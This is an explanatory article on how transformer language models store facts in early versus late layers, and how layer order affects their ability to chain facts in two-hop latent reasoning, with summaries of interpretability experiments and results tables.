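# Early-layer and late-layer storage of facts in transformers, and the generalisation each allows

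## Facts, layers and implications in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, in a fixed order. When a model learns a new fact, its weights can change mainly in the layers nearest the input, mainly in those nearest the output, or in both. The model can often repeat the fact in all three cases, but whether it can also use the fact to reach conclusions it wasn't trained on depends partly on which layers changed.

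Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, use invented facts such as “John Doe lives in Tokyo”. Suppose we finetune a pretrained model on that sentence. The sentence contains the answer to where John Doe lives. But to work out what language people speak in his city, the model has to combine the new fact with one it learned earlier, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

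Answering “Tokyo” is *direct recall*, which means completing a statement or answering a question about a fact much as the training text stated it. “People in John Doe's city speak Japanese” is an *implication*, which is a statement that did not appear in training but follows from a trained fact, usually combined with another fact. The question about language is a *two-hop question* because it links two facts through a shared entity. John Doe, who is mentioned in the question, is the head entity. The unmentioned link, Tokyo, is the bridge entity, and Japanese is the tail entity.

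In this example, the new fact supplies the first link and the model had already learned the second, so the result is a *first-hop implication*. In a *second-hop implication*, the new fact supplies the second link. For example, Feng and colleagues trained models on sentences like “The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe” and then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The models had already learned the first link, that the temple is in Tokyo.

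| | Head entity | First link | Bridge entity | Second link | Tail entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop implication | John Doe | lives in (new) | Tokyo | language (already known) | Japanese |
| Second-hop implication | Senso-ji temple | stands in (already known) | Tokyo | mayor (new) | John Doe |

*Out-of-context reasoning* means answering questions about the implications of facts a model was trained on when those facts are not in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition and tested the ability with fictitious chatbots. Models were trained on descriptions such as “The Pangolin chatbot answers in German”, then tested on whether they would reply in German when the prompt named Pangolin (one hop) or only the company that makes it (two hops). They failed until the training set included many paraphrases of each description,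 after which they succeeded at one-hop tasks and some two-hop ones. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for deducing implications by associating concepts, whether or not a causal link connects them. On this account, the same ability also produces hallucinations.

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, emphasises *latent reasoning*, which happens inside the network with no intermediate steps written out. Suppose a model is asked who won the literature Nobel in Taylor Swift's birth year. If it names Camilo José Cela at once, it has presumably combined two facts internally. If it first writes "1989", it has written out one of the steps. Often nobody can be sure that a model did not simply memorise the answer, as Evans grants, so there is good reason to run experiments with fictional people. Latent reasoning is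 no longer a marginal ability, though. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that recent models can do it with chains of two and even three real-world facts.

### The parts that matter

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for “Colosseum”, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note in their introduction to these methods. Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The running vector at one position is the *residual stream*. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

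$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and add to it, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something removes it.

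Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last word of a question can copy information from the position of “Doe”. It can read only from its own position and earlier ones.

The MLP works on each position separately, and most accounts treat it as the main store of facts, although attention heads have weights too and can hold some. In Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the MLP is a kind of lookup table:

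$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V.$$

Each row of the matrix $K$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the input vector $x$. The function $f$ turns the strength of each response into a coefficient. The output is the sum of the rows of $V$, called values, each weighted by the coefficient of its key. In the simplest picture, one key responds to “John Doe” and its value pushes the stream towards “Tokyo”.

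A transformer's MLP layers are much blurrier than a lookup table. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer and found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys. In at least about 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single value in it. Human annotators found a recognisable pattern behind each of 160 sampled keys. In layers 1–9 these were mostly shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, while topics such as television shows were more common in layers 10–16. These results are decent evidence that MLPs match patterns and retrieve associated content, but weak evidence about the depth at which a particular fact is stored, because the patterns found in later layers were topics rather than facts.

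*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. An MLP stores a set of facts if, for every subject, its output $g(k)$ on the subject's key vector $k$ has a larger inner product with the vector of the right answer than with that of any other answer. The margin is the difference between the right answer's inner product and a competitor's. Garcia and colleagues trained a block containing only attention, froze it, and inserted MLPs that held a set of facts. By this definition, the MLP stored the whole set as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero, but the combined block answered accurately only once that margin was clearly above zero, because attention delivers a noisy version of the key. A stored fact can therefore still be hard to retrieve. This probably matters more in a two-hop question, where the key for the second lookup comes from an earlier lookup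 rather than from a word in the prompt.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a small set of texts. It turns the pretrained weights $W$ into new weights $W'$, and the difference $W' - W$ is the *weight change*. Anything the model learned from “John Doe lives in Tokyo” must be in the weight change. Feng and colleagues compare this to sending a message, where fine-tuning is the sender, the weight change is the channel, and the model answering a question later is the receiver. The training sentence doesn't determine which questions the model will later get, or whether it will need the fact as a first or a second link.

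A standard transformer also uses each layer once per token. It runs from the first layer to the last, outputs one token, appends it to the text, and runs again for the next. The layers do not share weights, so storing a fact in the weights of layer 10 does not make it available in layer 30. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose post *interpreting GPT* introduced one of the methods described below, calls the limited number of layers a deadline for turning the input into a prediction.

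### Why the order of layers matters

Suppose the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo is stored only in layer 20, and the fact that people in Tokyo speak Japanese is stored only in layer 10. When the model is asked which language people speak in John Doe's city, it passes through layer 10 before anything in the residual stream represents Tokyo, so nothing matches the key that would retrieve "Japanese". Layer 20 then retrieves "Tokyo", but layer 10 has already run. If the two facts swapped layers, the chain could work. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, state that a model can chain two facts in one pass only if it retrieves the first at an earlier layer than the second.

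This condition concerns depth (which layer), not position (which token). In “The people in the city John Doe is from speak”, the model might retrieve “Tokyo” at the position of “Doe” and “Japanese” at the position of “speak”, several tokens later. It must still retrieve “Japanese” in a later layer than “Tokyo”, because information can't move back to an earlier layer within a single pass. An attention head in layer 11 reads other positions as they stand after layer 10, so a result that appears at “Doe” in layer 20 can reach “speak” in layer 21 at the earliest.

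In an idealised case where each fact is stored once, at an independent, uniformly random depth, symmetry gives a 50% chance that the first fact comes before the second. In a model with 32 discrete layers, the chance is 31/64, or about 48%, because two facts in the same MLP cannot be chained. Balesni and colleagues use the 50% figure as a benchmark, reasoning that models should get about half of two-hop questions right if bad ordering were the only obstacle. They regard this as a lower bound because a model may store a fact more than once.

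The effect of redundancy is easy to work out. Let A stand for a copy of the first fact and B for a copy of the second, with two copies of each. From the input upwards there are six equally likely patterns: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. The chain needs only one A somewhere before one B, so it fails only for BBAA. The probability of a usable order is therefore

$$1 - \frac{2!\,2!}{4!} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

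If $a$ copies of the first fact and $b$ copies of the second are randomly ordered across layers, the probability that at least one copy of the first comes before a copy of the second is $1 - a!\,b!/(a+b)!$. With three copies of each, this is 95%. If models store facts at all redundantly, bad ordering alone should cause few failures.

Real facts are not stored at random depths. Suppose instead that training controls the depth of the new fact and places a single copy a fraction $x$ of the way up the stack, while the known fact stays at a uniformly random depth. A first-hop implication requires the known fact to lie above the new one, which has probability $1 - x$, and a second-hop implication requires it to lie below, which has probability $x$. A new fact a quarter of the way up could then support three-quarters of first-hop implications but only a quarter of second-hop ones. Adding another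 copy three-quarters of the way up makes both figures three-quarters. The toy model predicts that early storage favours first-hop implications and late storage favours second-hop ones, which is also what Feng and colleagues found.

Studies draw the boundary between "early" and "late" layers in different places. Feng and colleagues count the first 24 layers of the 32-layer model OLMo-7b as early and the last 8 as late. Balesni and colleagues trained first-link facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, and second-link facts into layers 12–24, so layer 20, which Feng and colleagues count as early, falls in the later range.

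The right order is necessary for a latent chain but does not guarantee one. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained in this way still failed to combine two invented facts without written steps. A later layer must also be able to use the bridge entity in the form the earlier layer produced, which the right order does not ensure.

The constraint disappears when the model writes out its steps. Once it has written “Tokyo”, the next run starts at the first layer with “Tokyo” in its input, so it no longer matters which layer holds the fact about Japanese. Another solution is a looped transformer, an architecture that passes its data through the same layers more than once. A fact stored too early to use in the first loop is then available again in the second. Looping alone may not be enough, however. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested two-hop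 questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example, and both a standard and a looped transformer answered almost none of them. They then built three looped variants that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the vector the model would receive if the entity were a word in its input. Two of them answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer.

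### Finding where a fact is

Four methods recur in the experiments. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state already favours at a given layer and position, but it doesn't show whether later layers use this information. *Activation patching* copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another to test whether that state is enough to change the answer. A *weight reset* returns chosen layers to their pretrained weights after fine-tuning to show how much the model's performance depends on the changes in those layers. *Layer-restricted fine-tuning* keeps some layers frozen at their pretrained weights to show what the model can learn when only the other layers are trained.

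*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to study two-hop questions. At the position of the second relation, the probability of the relation's own token fell after layer 5 while that of the final answer rose, so the study treats layer 5 as the transition between the two hops. These results suggest that the first hop happens before the second, but an intervention is needed to test that order.

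Activation patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. If copying a state from a run on “The Louvre is in” into a run on “The Colosseum is in” produces “Paris”, the state was sufficient to produce that answer there. To test whether a state is necessary, researchers replace it in a run that works and check whether the output gets worse. These tests can disagree when components are redundant. If either of two components can supply the answer, disrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who only disrupts them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some components also compensate when others fail, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

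If direct recall survives resetting the late layers' weights, the remaining layers are sufficient for recall. But the late layers may still have held a second copy of the fact, and a second-hop implication may have depended on that copy.

Feng and colleagues use a weight reset after ordinary fine-tuning to study where a fact is stored when every layer is free to change, and layer-restricted fine-tuning to study where it can be stored when only some layers can change. The two methods can give sharply different results for the same layers. Resetting the first 24 layers of OLMo-7b after ordinary fine-tuning damaged direct recall, so recall had depended heavily on those layers. Freezing the same layers from the start left direct recall perfect, because the last 8 layers learned the facts instead.

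The same distinction arises in knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a trained model by altering selected weights. Researchers often tested a claim about where a fact is stored, such as one based on causal tracing (a form of activation patching), by editing that location and seeing whether the model's answer changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) object that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best one to edit. An edit may work just as well in a layer that never stored the old fact.

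## How pretrained models answer two-hop questions

The simplest case is a pretrained model without fine-tuning. Two-hop questions test whether it can combine two facts it learned in pretraining without writing out the first step. Because neither fact is new, these questions are neither first-hop nor second-hop implications. But they show which layers usually perform each lookup, and a newly learned fact has to fit into that arrangement.

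### Testing each hop separately

A model's accuracy on two-hop questions reveals little about how it answers them, because it may have memorised the right answers, and a wrong answer doesn't show which hop failed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) instead tested each hop inside the network. They used facts from the public database Wikidata to write TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". Each two-hop question, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", is paired with a one-hop question, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (weights).

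For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at that token after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the model's *entity recall* is

$$R(x^{\ell}) = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{\text{bridge}}.$$

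They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, swapping either the head entity ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out who the singer is, recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher with the original wording in more than the 50% of cases expected by chance. When the head entity was swapped, it was higher in up to 71% of cases in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model. Swapping the relation is a harder test, because the song's title remains and might raise recall of Stevie Wonder whatever the question asks about it. The corresponding figures for that test were 63% and 76%.

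The second-hop test checks whether the model makes use of the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues nudged the vector in the direction that increases recall fastest,

$$\hat{x}^{\ell}(\alpha) = x^{\ell} + \alpha \nabla R(x^{\ell}),$$

and asked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop question moved closer to its predictions for the one-hop partner. They measured closeness with cross-entropy, averaged over both directions, and looked at the sign of its derivative at $\alpha = 0$. A tiny improvement therefore counts as much as a large one. The nudge helped in at most 64% of cases in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B and 61% in the 70B. So the first hop improved with size and the second did not.

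With the head entity swapped, both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases in the 7B model, against 25% by chance. If the tests were independent, their separate success rates of 71% and 64% would give about 45%, so the joint figure adds little to what each test shows by itself. This comparison is rough because the peaks fall in different layers.

The averages also hide wide variation between question types. When the question asked for a country's anthem and identified the country by its leader, both tests succeeded in 66–82% of cases, regardless of model size or which part of the description changed. Other types showed almost no evidence of two-hop reasoning. The 70B model did best, with 12 of the 52 types (23%) passing the 64% threshold for strong evidence. An 80% success rate on each hop would give 64% for both, so the "more than 80%" in the paper's abstract overstates the success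 rate for the full chain.

With the head entity swapped, recall in the 7B model peaked in layer 31, the last of its 32 layers (numbered from 0), so no later layer could use the bridge entity. This seems to conflict with the argument that the first lookup must happen in an earlier layer than the second. But an earlier layer could represent Stevie Wonder in some form other than a prediction of his name, and the logit lens would not detect it.

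### Where the bridge entity and the answer appear

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for that other form with Patchscopes, a method that gets a model to put one of its hidden vectors into words. They ran a model on a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and took the vector at one position after one layer. They then substituted it for the placeholder "x" at the end of a second prompt, which described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each. If the model went on to write about John Lennon, the bridge entity, they counted him as readable from that vector. They tried inserting the vector at every layer and sampled three continuations each time, so there were many chances to detect an entity.

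For each of six models, the study compared two groups of questions from a pool of 82,020. In the successes, the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly. In the failures, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop question wrong. Since the model could recall both facts directly, something else caused these failures.

The table gives the average layer at which each stage first appeared, with successes before the slash and failures after it.

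| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity readable at the head entity | Information moves to the last token | Tail entity readable at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
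| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

The successes follow the expected order in all six models. The bridge entity first becomes readable at the end of the head entity's name, then information moves from there to the last token of the question, and then the tail entity becomes readable at that token. To detect the middle stage, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the head entity to the last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also decoded the bridge entity at the last token in two ways.

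They describe the first hop as happening in the early layers and the second in the "mid-upper" ones, without a fixed boundary. The bridge entity first becomes readable between 14% and 34% of the way through the layers, and the tail entity between 38% and 51%. The layers that make the tail entity the top prediction come later, past the 60% mark in every model. Both entities therefore first become readable in the early layers, as Feng and colleagues define them.

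Biran and colleagues report that the bridge entity generally appears at a later layer in the failures than in the successes. The difference is clear in Llama 3 8B, where the average rises from layer 8.9 to 11.9. It is smaller in Llama 3 70B and Pythia 12B, negligible in Llama 2 7B, and slightly reversed in the other two models. The middle stage shows a more consistent difference, with information moving to the last token at an earlier layer in the failures in five of the six models. In the Llama 3 8B failures it moved at layer 7.5 on average, more than four layers before the bridge entity was readable, so the last token may have collected its information too soon. These averages need some caution because each covers only the cases in which the method detected anything, and in the failures any change to the generated text counted as a detection.

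### Back-patching

If the bridge entity arrives too late for the layers that hold the second fact, then sending it back to those layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*, a form of activation patching in which both runs use the same question:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong, and record the vector at one position after a later layer, say layer 18.
2. Start a second run on the same question.
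3. When the second run reaches an earlier layer, say layer 6, replace the vector at the same position with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the answer is now right.

The recorded vector passes through layers 7 to 18 again. If it represents John Lennon, and one of those layers holds the fact about his wife, the model has a second chance to retrieve "Yoko Ono". The procedure changes no weights, and the researcher doesn't need to know the bridge entity.

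Patching repaired between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 8B, it repaired 39% at the head entity and 47% at the last token. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 57% and 58%. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, the repairs came mostly from copying upper-layer vectors into lower layers.

The second fact was probably stored in the early layers but not in the late ones. The model could recall the fact when asked directly, so its weights held it somewhere. In a normal run, the model failed to retrieve it after resolving the bridge entity, but it succeeded when given a second pass through lower layers.

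Storage requirements also give a reason to expect gaps of this kind. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) calculates that, with $|N|$ people and $|R|$ relations between them, a table of all the one-hop facts takes about $|N||R|\log|N|$ bits. Memorising the answer to every two-hop question takes $|N||R|^2\log|N|$ bits, or $|R|$ times as much. A transformer that chains facts seems to need a second copy of the one-hop table in later layers, but two copies still take less space than memorising every answer if there are more than two relations. That saving only matters if the training data repeatedly includes two-hop questions about the same facts. Ordinary text rarely does so for an obscure person's birthplace, so pretraining probably creates little pressure to make the second copy.

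*Back Attention* (2025) builds the same idea into the architecture by letting lower layers attend, after a normal pass, to what higher layers computed. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned its task faster than one without it.

### What else could explain the repairs

The repair rates are an upper limit on what back-patching achieves, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if *any* pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some will work by luck. They acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical method until someone can choose the pair in advance. Questions the model already got right stayed at 100% under the same rule, since each needed only one pair that left the answer correct.

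*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) tested back-patching with 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions, then re-tested the best two pairs. In the control, the copied vector came from a different question with a different answer. In the first run, copying layer 16 into layer 13 scored 36.7% and the control scored 29.0%, so most of the score didn't depend on what the copied vector contained. Because the best pair changed between runs, the paper concludes that back-patching effects of this size are an unreliable sign of where the second hop happens.

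That verdict seems slightly too harsh given the figures behind it. The 16-to-13 layer pair beat its control in all four comparisons, including by 8.6 percentage points on 420 fresh questions (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 12.1). The other pair, 19 to 10, did well in one run, but that result did not repeat. The effect is probably real, but an advantage of a few points for one pair of layers is a much weaker result than repairing up to two-thirds of failures.

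Even when back-patching genuinely corrects an answer, the late layers may have held the fact all along. If the last token collected its information too early, as the timings for Llama 3 8B suggest, back-patching gives it another chance to read the bridge entity from the head entity's position. Some failures may also have nothing to do with the second lookup. In 33–65% of failures, Patchscopes could already decode the right answer from the last token, but the model gave a different one. In those cases, a second pass may just strengthen a right answer that another answer had outranked.

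Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that models work through the hops in order. They argue that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer, and that back-patching works by restoring the early recall. Their best evidence comes from four-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the head entity only at layer 5.6. If the model resolved the hops in order, the bridge entity should become readable before the final answer.

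For two-hop questions, though, the sequential account still holds. Liu and colleagues found that the bridge entity appeared first, at layer 4.6, and the tail entity at 10.1. Disturbing the last token's early states affected the answer a lot in GPT-J, an older and weaker model, but much less in Llama 3 8B. The exact layer numbers are less reliable than the order. Both teams used Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B, but Liu and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 4.6, while the other team found it at 8.9 on its questions.

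### Shortcuts

A model may also skip the bridge entity. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in plenty of text, so training could link the song to her directly. Such a link takes only one lookup and can be stored at any depth, so a correct answer that relies on it isn't evidence about the order of two facts. A fact that the model learned only in fine-tuning won't have such a link. If shortcuts explain most of the successes in pretrained models, those successes are poor evidence of what a model can infer from a new fact.

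Biran and colleagues tried to exclude questions that a model could answer through shortcuts. They deleted parts of each question and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they dropped the question for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10–14% of the pool, depending on the model. The filter detects guesses based on popular answers and strong associations between the entity in the question and the answer. It can't detect a memorised answer to the complete question, because the model may need all the words to recall it. A model might also fail on a shortened question only because the wording is odd.

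A comparison between datasets suggests that models do much better on two-hop questions when the combination of facts is familiar. On MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions for which it got both single facts right, based on counts from Liu and colleagues. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses facts that rarely occur together, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, got 9.7%. The questions differ in other ways too, and some of Greenblatt's need a little arithmetic, but it's hard to see why GPT-4 would do so much worse unless familiar combinations were helping Llama.

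Balesni and colleagues ruled out shortcuts by inventing facts. After fine-tuning on a statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, models could often answer who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No pretraining text links this Kevin to Guido van Rossum, so the models must have combined the new fact with one from pretraining. Shortcuts therefore can't explain every correct two-hop answer. Models failed to chain two invented facts from separate training documents, but succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document. Balesni and colleagues warn that invented facts may be harder for models to use than facts from pretraining, so a failure to chain them doesn't prove that a model can't do latent reasoning.

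### How well larger and newer models do

Latent two-hop reasoning seems to emerge late in pretraining. In part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers and three other kinds of model from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and mostly on 1 trillion tokens. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, then introduced three more people, each described only as sharing a birth year with someone in the first group. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

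Every model came within five points of that except the 8B transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. On single-fact questions, which asked for a birth year stated directly in the prompt, the models scored at least 99.1% without the extra text. Changing the wording or asking about other attributes, such as cities and colleges, made no real difference to the two-hop result.

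These facts were in the prompt rather than the weights, and attention heads at any depth could have read them, so storage in the wrong layers can't explain the failure. A model has to learn to use the result of one lookup in the next before it can matter where its facts are stored, and 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of ordinary text were barely enough to learn this.

Much larger models have learned to answer some two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt after the question raised these scores to 60% and 34%, and raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. All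 the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and puts the risk that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores at a bit under 10%.

Counting adds token positions but no layers, so in a standard transformer it can't make up for facts stored in the wrong order across layers. If Gemini 3 Pro is a standard transformer, the 14 points it gained on two-hop questions came from something else, perhaps more attempts at the same lookups, and the order of its stored facts alone can't explain all of its original failures.

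Greenblatt's results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit the layer-order argument better. The model did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions, scoring below 31%. But it got 85% on questions that asked for the sum of an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, which require two stored facts that can be looked up in parallel. It also chained two or three facts perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem. Its difficulty was in using one stored fact to look up another, which is the case where depth should matter. The tasks also differ in difficulty in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

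The number of hops that models can do without written steps has since risen again. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do roughly four or five, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol can do two or three. One hypothesis in the post is that looping, which runs the same layers more than once, helps. If so, part of the recent progress would come from relaxing the constraint on layer order, and would be little evidence about whether ordinary transformers have become better at storing facts where a second hop can use them.

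## Learning from direct statements and from indirect references

A well-known fact usually appears in many different pretraining texts. Fine-tuning may present a new fact in only a few sentences, and their form affects what the model can infer from the fact. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught models the same invented facts through two kinds of text. Models trained on either kind could answer simple questions about the facts, but only one kind led to good scores on questions that required inference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned two different things and stored them in different layers.

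Next-word prediction may reward a shortcut. A model can complete "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" by learning that "Copperton" goes with "Andoria" and "capital", whatever the sentence asserts. These word pairings are called *co-occurrence statistics*. A *factual association* is the knowledge that Copperton is Andoria's capital, in a form the model can use for other purposes. There is evidence that models use the shortcut. Kang and Choi (2023) found in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* that models often choose a word that frequently appears near the subject over the right answer, such as Toronto instead of Ottawa for the capital of Canada.

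### Stating a fact and referring to it

The dataset, Country-city-animals, contains 20 facts about the capitals of invented countries and 20 about the animals those capitals are famous for. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. Zhang and colleagues wrote each fact in two forms. *Narrative* text states the fact directly, using ten templates. *Referencing* text uses three templates and never directly states which city is the capital.

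| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrative | The capital city of Andoria is Copperton. |
| Referencing, with colours | Ghalenoth is colored in red. Dravendel is colored in blue. Copperton is colored in green. Tivarion is colored in yellow. The capital city of Andoria is colored in green. |
| Referencing, as a question | Which city is the capital city of Andoria? A. Ghalenoth B. Dravendel C. Copperton D. Tivarion Answer: C |

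The third Referencing template is the same multiple-choice question with the options placed first. The colours and letters change at random from passage to passage, so the link between Copperton and "green" is useful only in this passage. To predict the last word, the model has to work out which city is the capital and then find that city's colour.

Zhang and colleagues say that a head entity $h$, relation $r$ and tail entity $t$ statistically co-occur if

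$$p(t, r, h) > p(t', r, h) \quad \text{for every } t' \neq t,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the words appear together in a passage. Narrative text meets this condition. In a Referencing passage, Andoria appears with four cities, and co-occurrence alone can't pick out the right one.

This is true within a passage but probably not across the whole corpus. If each passage takes its three decoys at random from the other 19 cities, a given decoy appears in about one in six Andoria passages, while Copperton appears in all of them. A model could still learn the pairing from how often the names appear together. The more important difference may be how the model has to use the fact. Narrative text trains it to produce the name "Copperton", whereas referencing text requires it to identify Copperton internally and use the result to choose something else, which is a small piece of latent reasoning.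 It also has to identify the city early enough for later layers to look up its colour. This could shift storage of the fact towards the lower layers, although that is a conjecture.

### The comparison ratio and the negation ratio

To find out what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a trained model assigned to the tail entity in different statements:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)}, \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)}.$$

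The comparison ratio is the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is", divided by the probability of a random other city. It measures whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability, which either co-occurrence statistics or a factual association would cause. The negation ratio is the probability of "Copperton" after "is", divided by its probability after "is not". This ratio should be well above 1 if the model has learned the fact, but close to 1 if it is only matching words, because "not" should then make little difference.

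After Narrative training, LLaMA 3 8B had a log comparison ratio of 13.6 and a log negation ratio of 0.003. If these are natural logarithms, the model assigned Copperton about 800,000 times the probability of a random city, and almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". After Referencing training, the log ratios were 2.1 and 3.4, or ratios of about 8 and 30. LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

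The negation ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often ignore "not" even when they have learned the fact. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models questions such as what is *not* the capital of Spain. Models that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The rate was highest for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the model that Zhang and colleagues used. Models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Narrative training had made LLaMA 3 8B extremely confident, so its failure to react to "not" may partly reflect that confidence. Questions that require the model to use the fact are a better test.

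### What the models could infer

Zhang and colleagues tested direct recall and four less direct uses of the facts. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the models answered without writing out any steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Narrative training before the slash and Referencing training after it.

| Task | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97.5 | 100 / 95.0 |
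| Multiple choice | 58.2 / 98.8 | 42.5 / 100 | 53.1 / 98.8 |
| Reverse question | 52.5 / 97.5 | 36.2 / 95.0 | 49.9 / 92.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0 / 84.0 | 61.0 / 94.0 | 55.0 / 68.0 |
| Two-hop question | 38.8 / 92.5 | 35.0 / 91.2 | 36.2 / 81.2 |

An indirect reasoning question might be, "Which runs faster, the animal Copperton is famous for or the one Northbridge is famous for?" The model must retrieve two new facts and combine them with what it had already learned about lions and turtles. Guessing between two answers should score about 50%, so the Narrative-trained models did only slightly better than chance.

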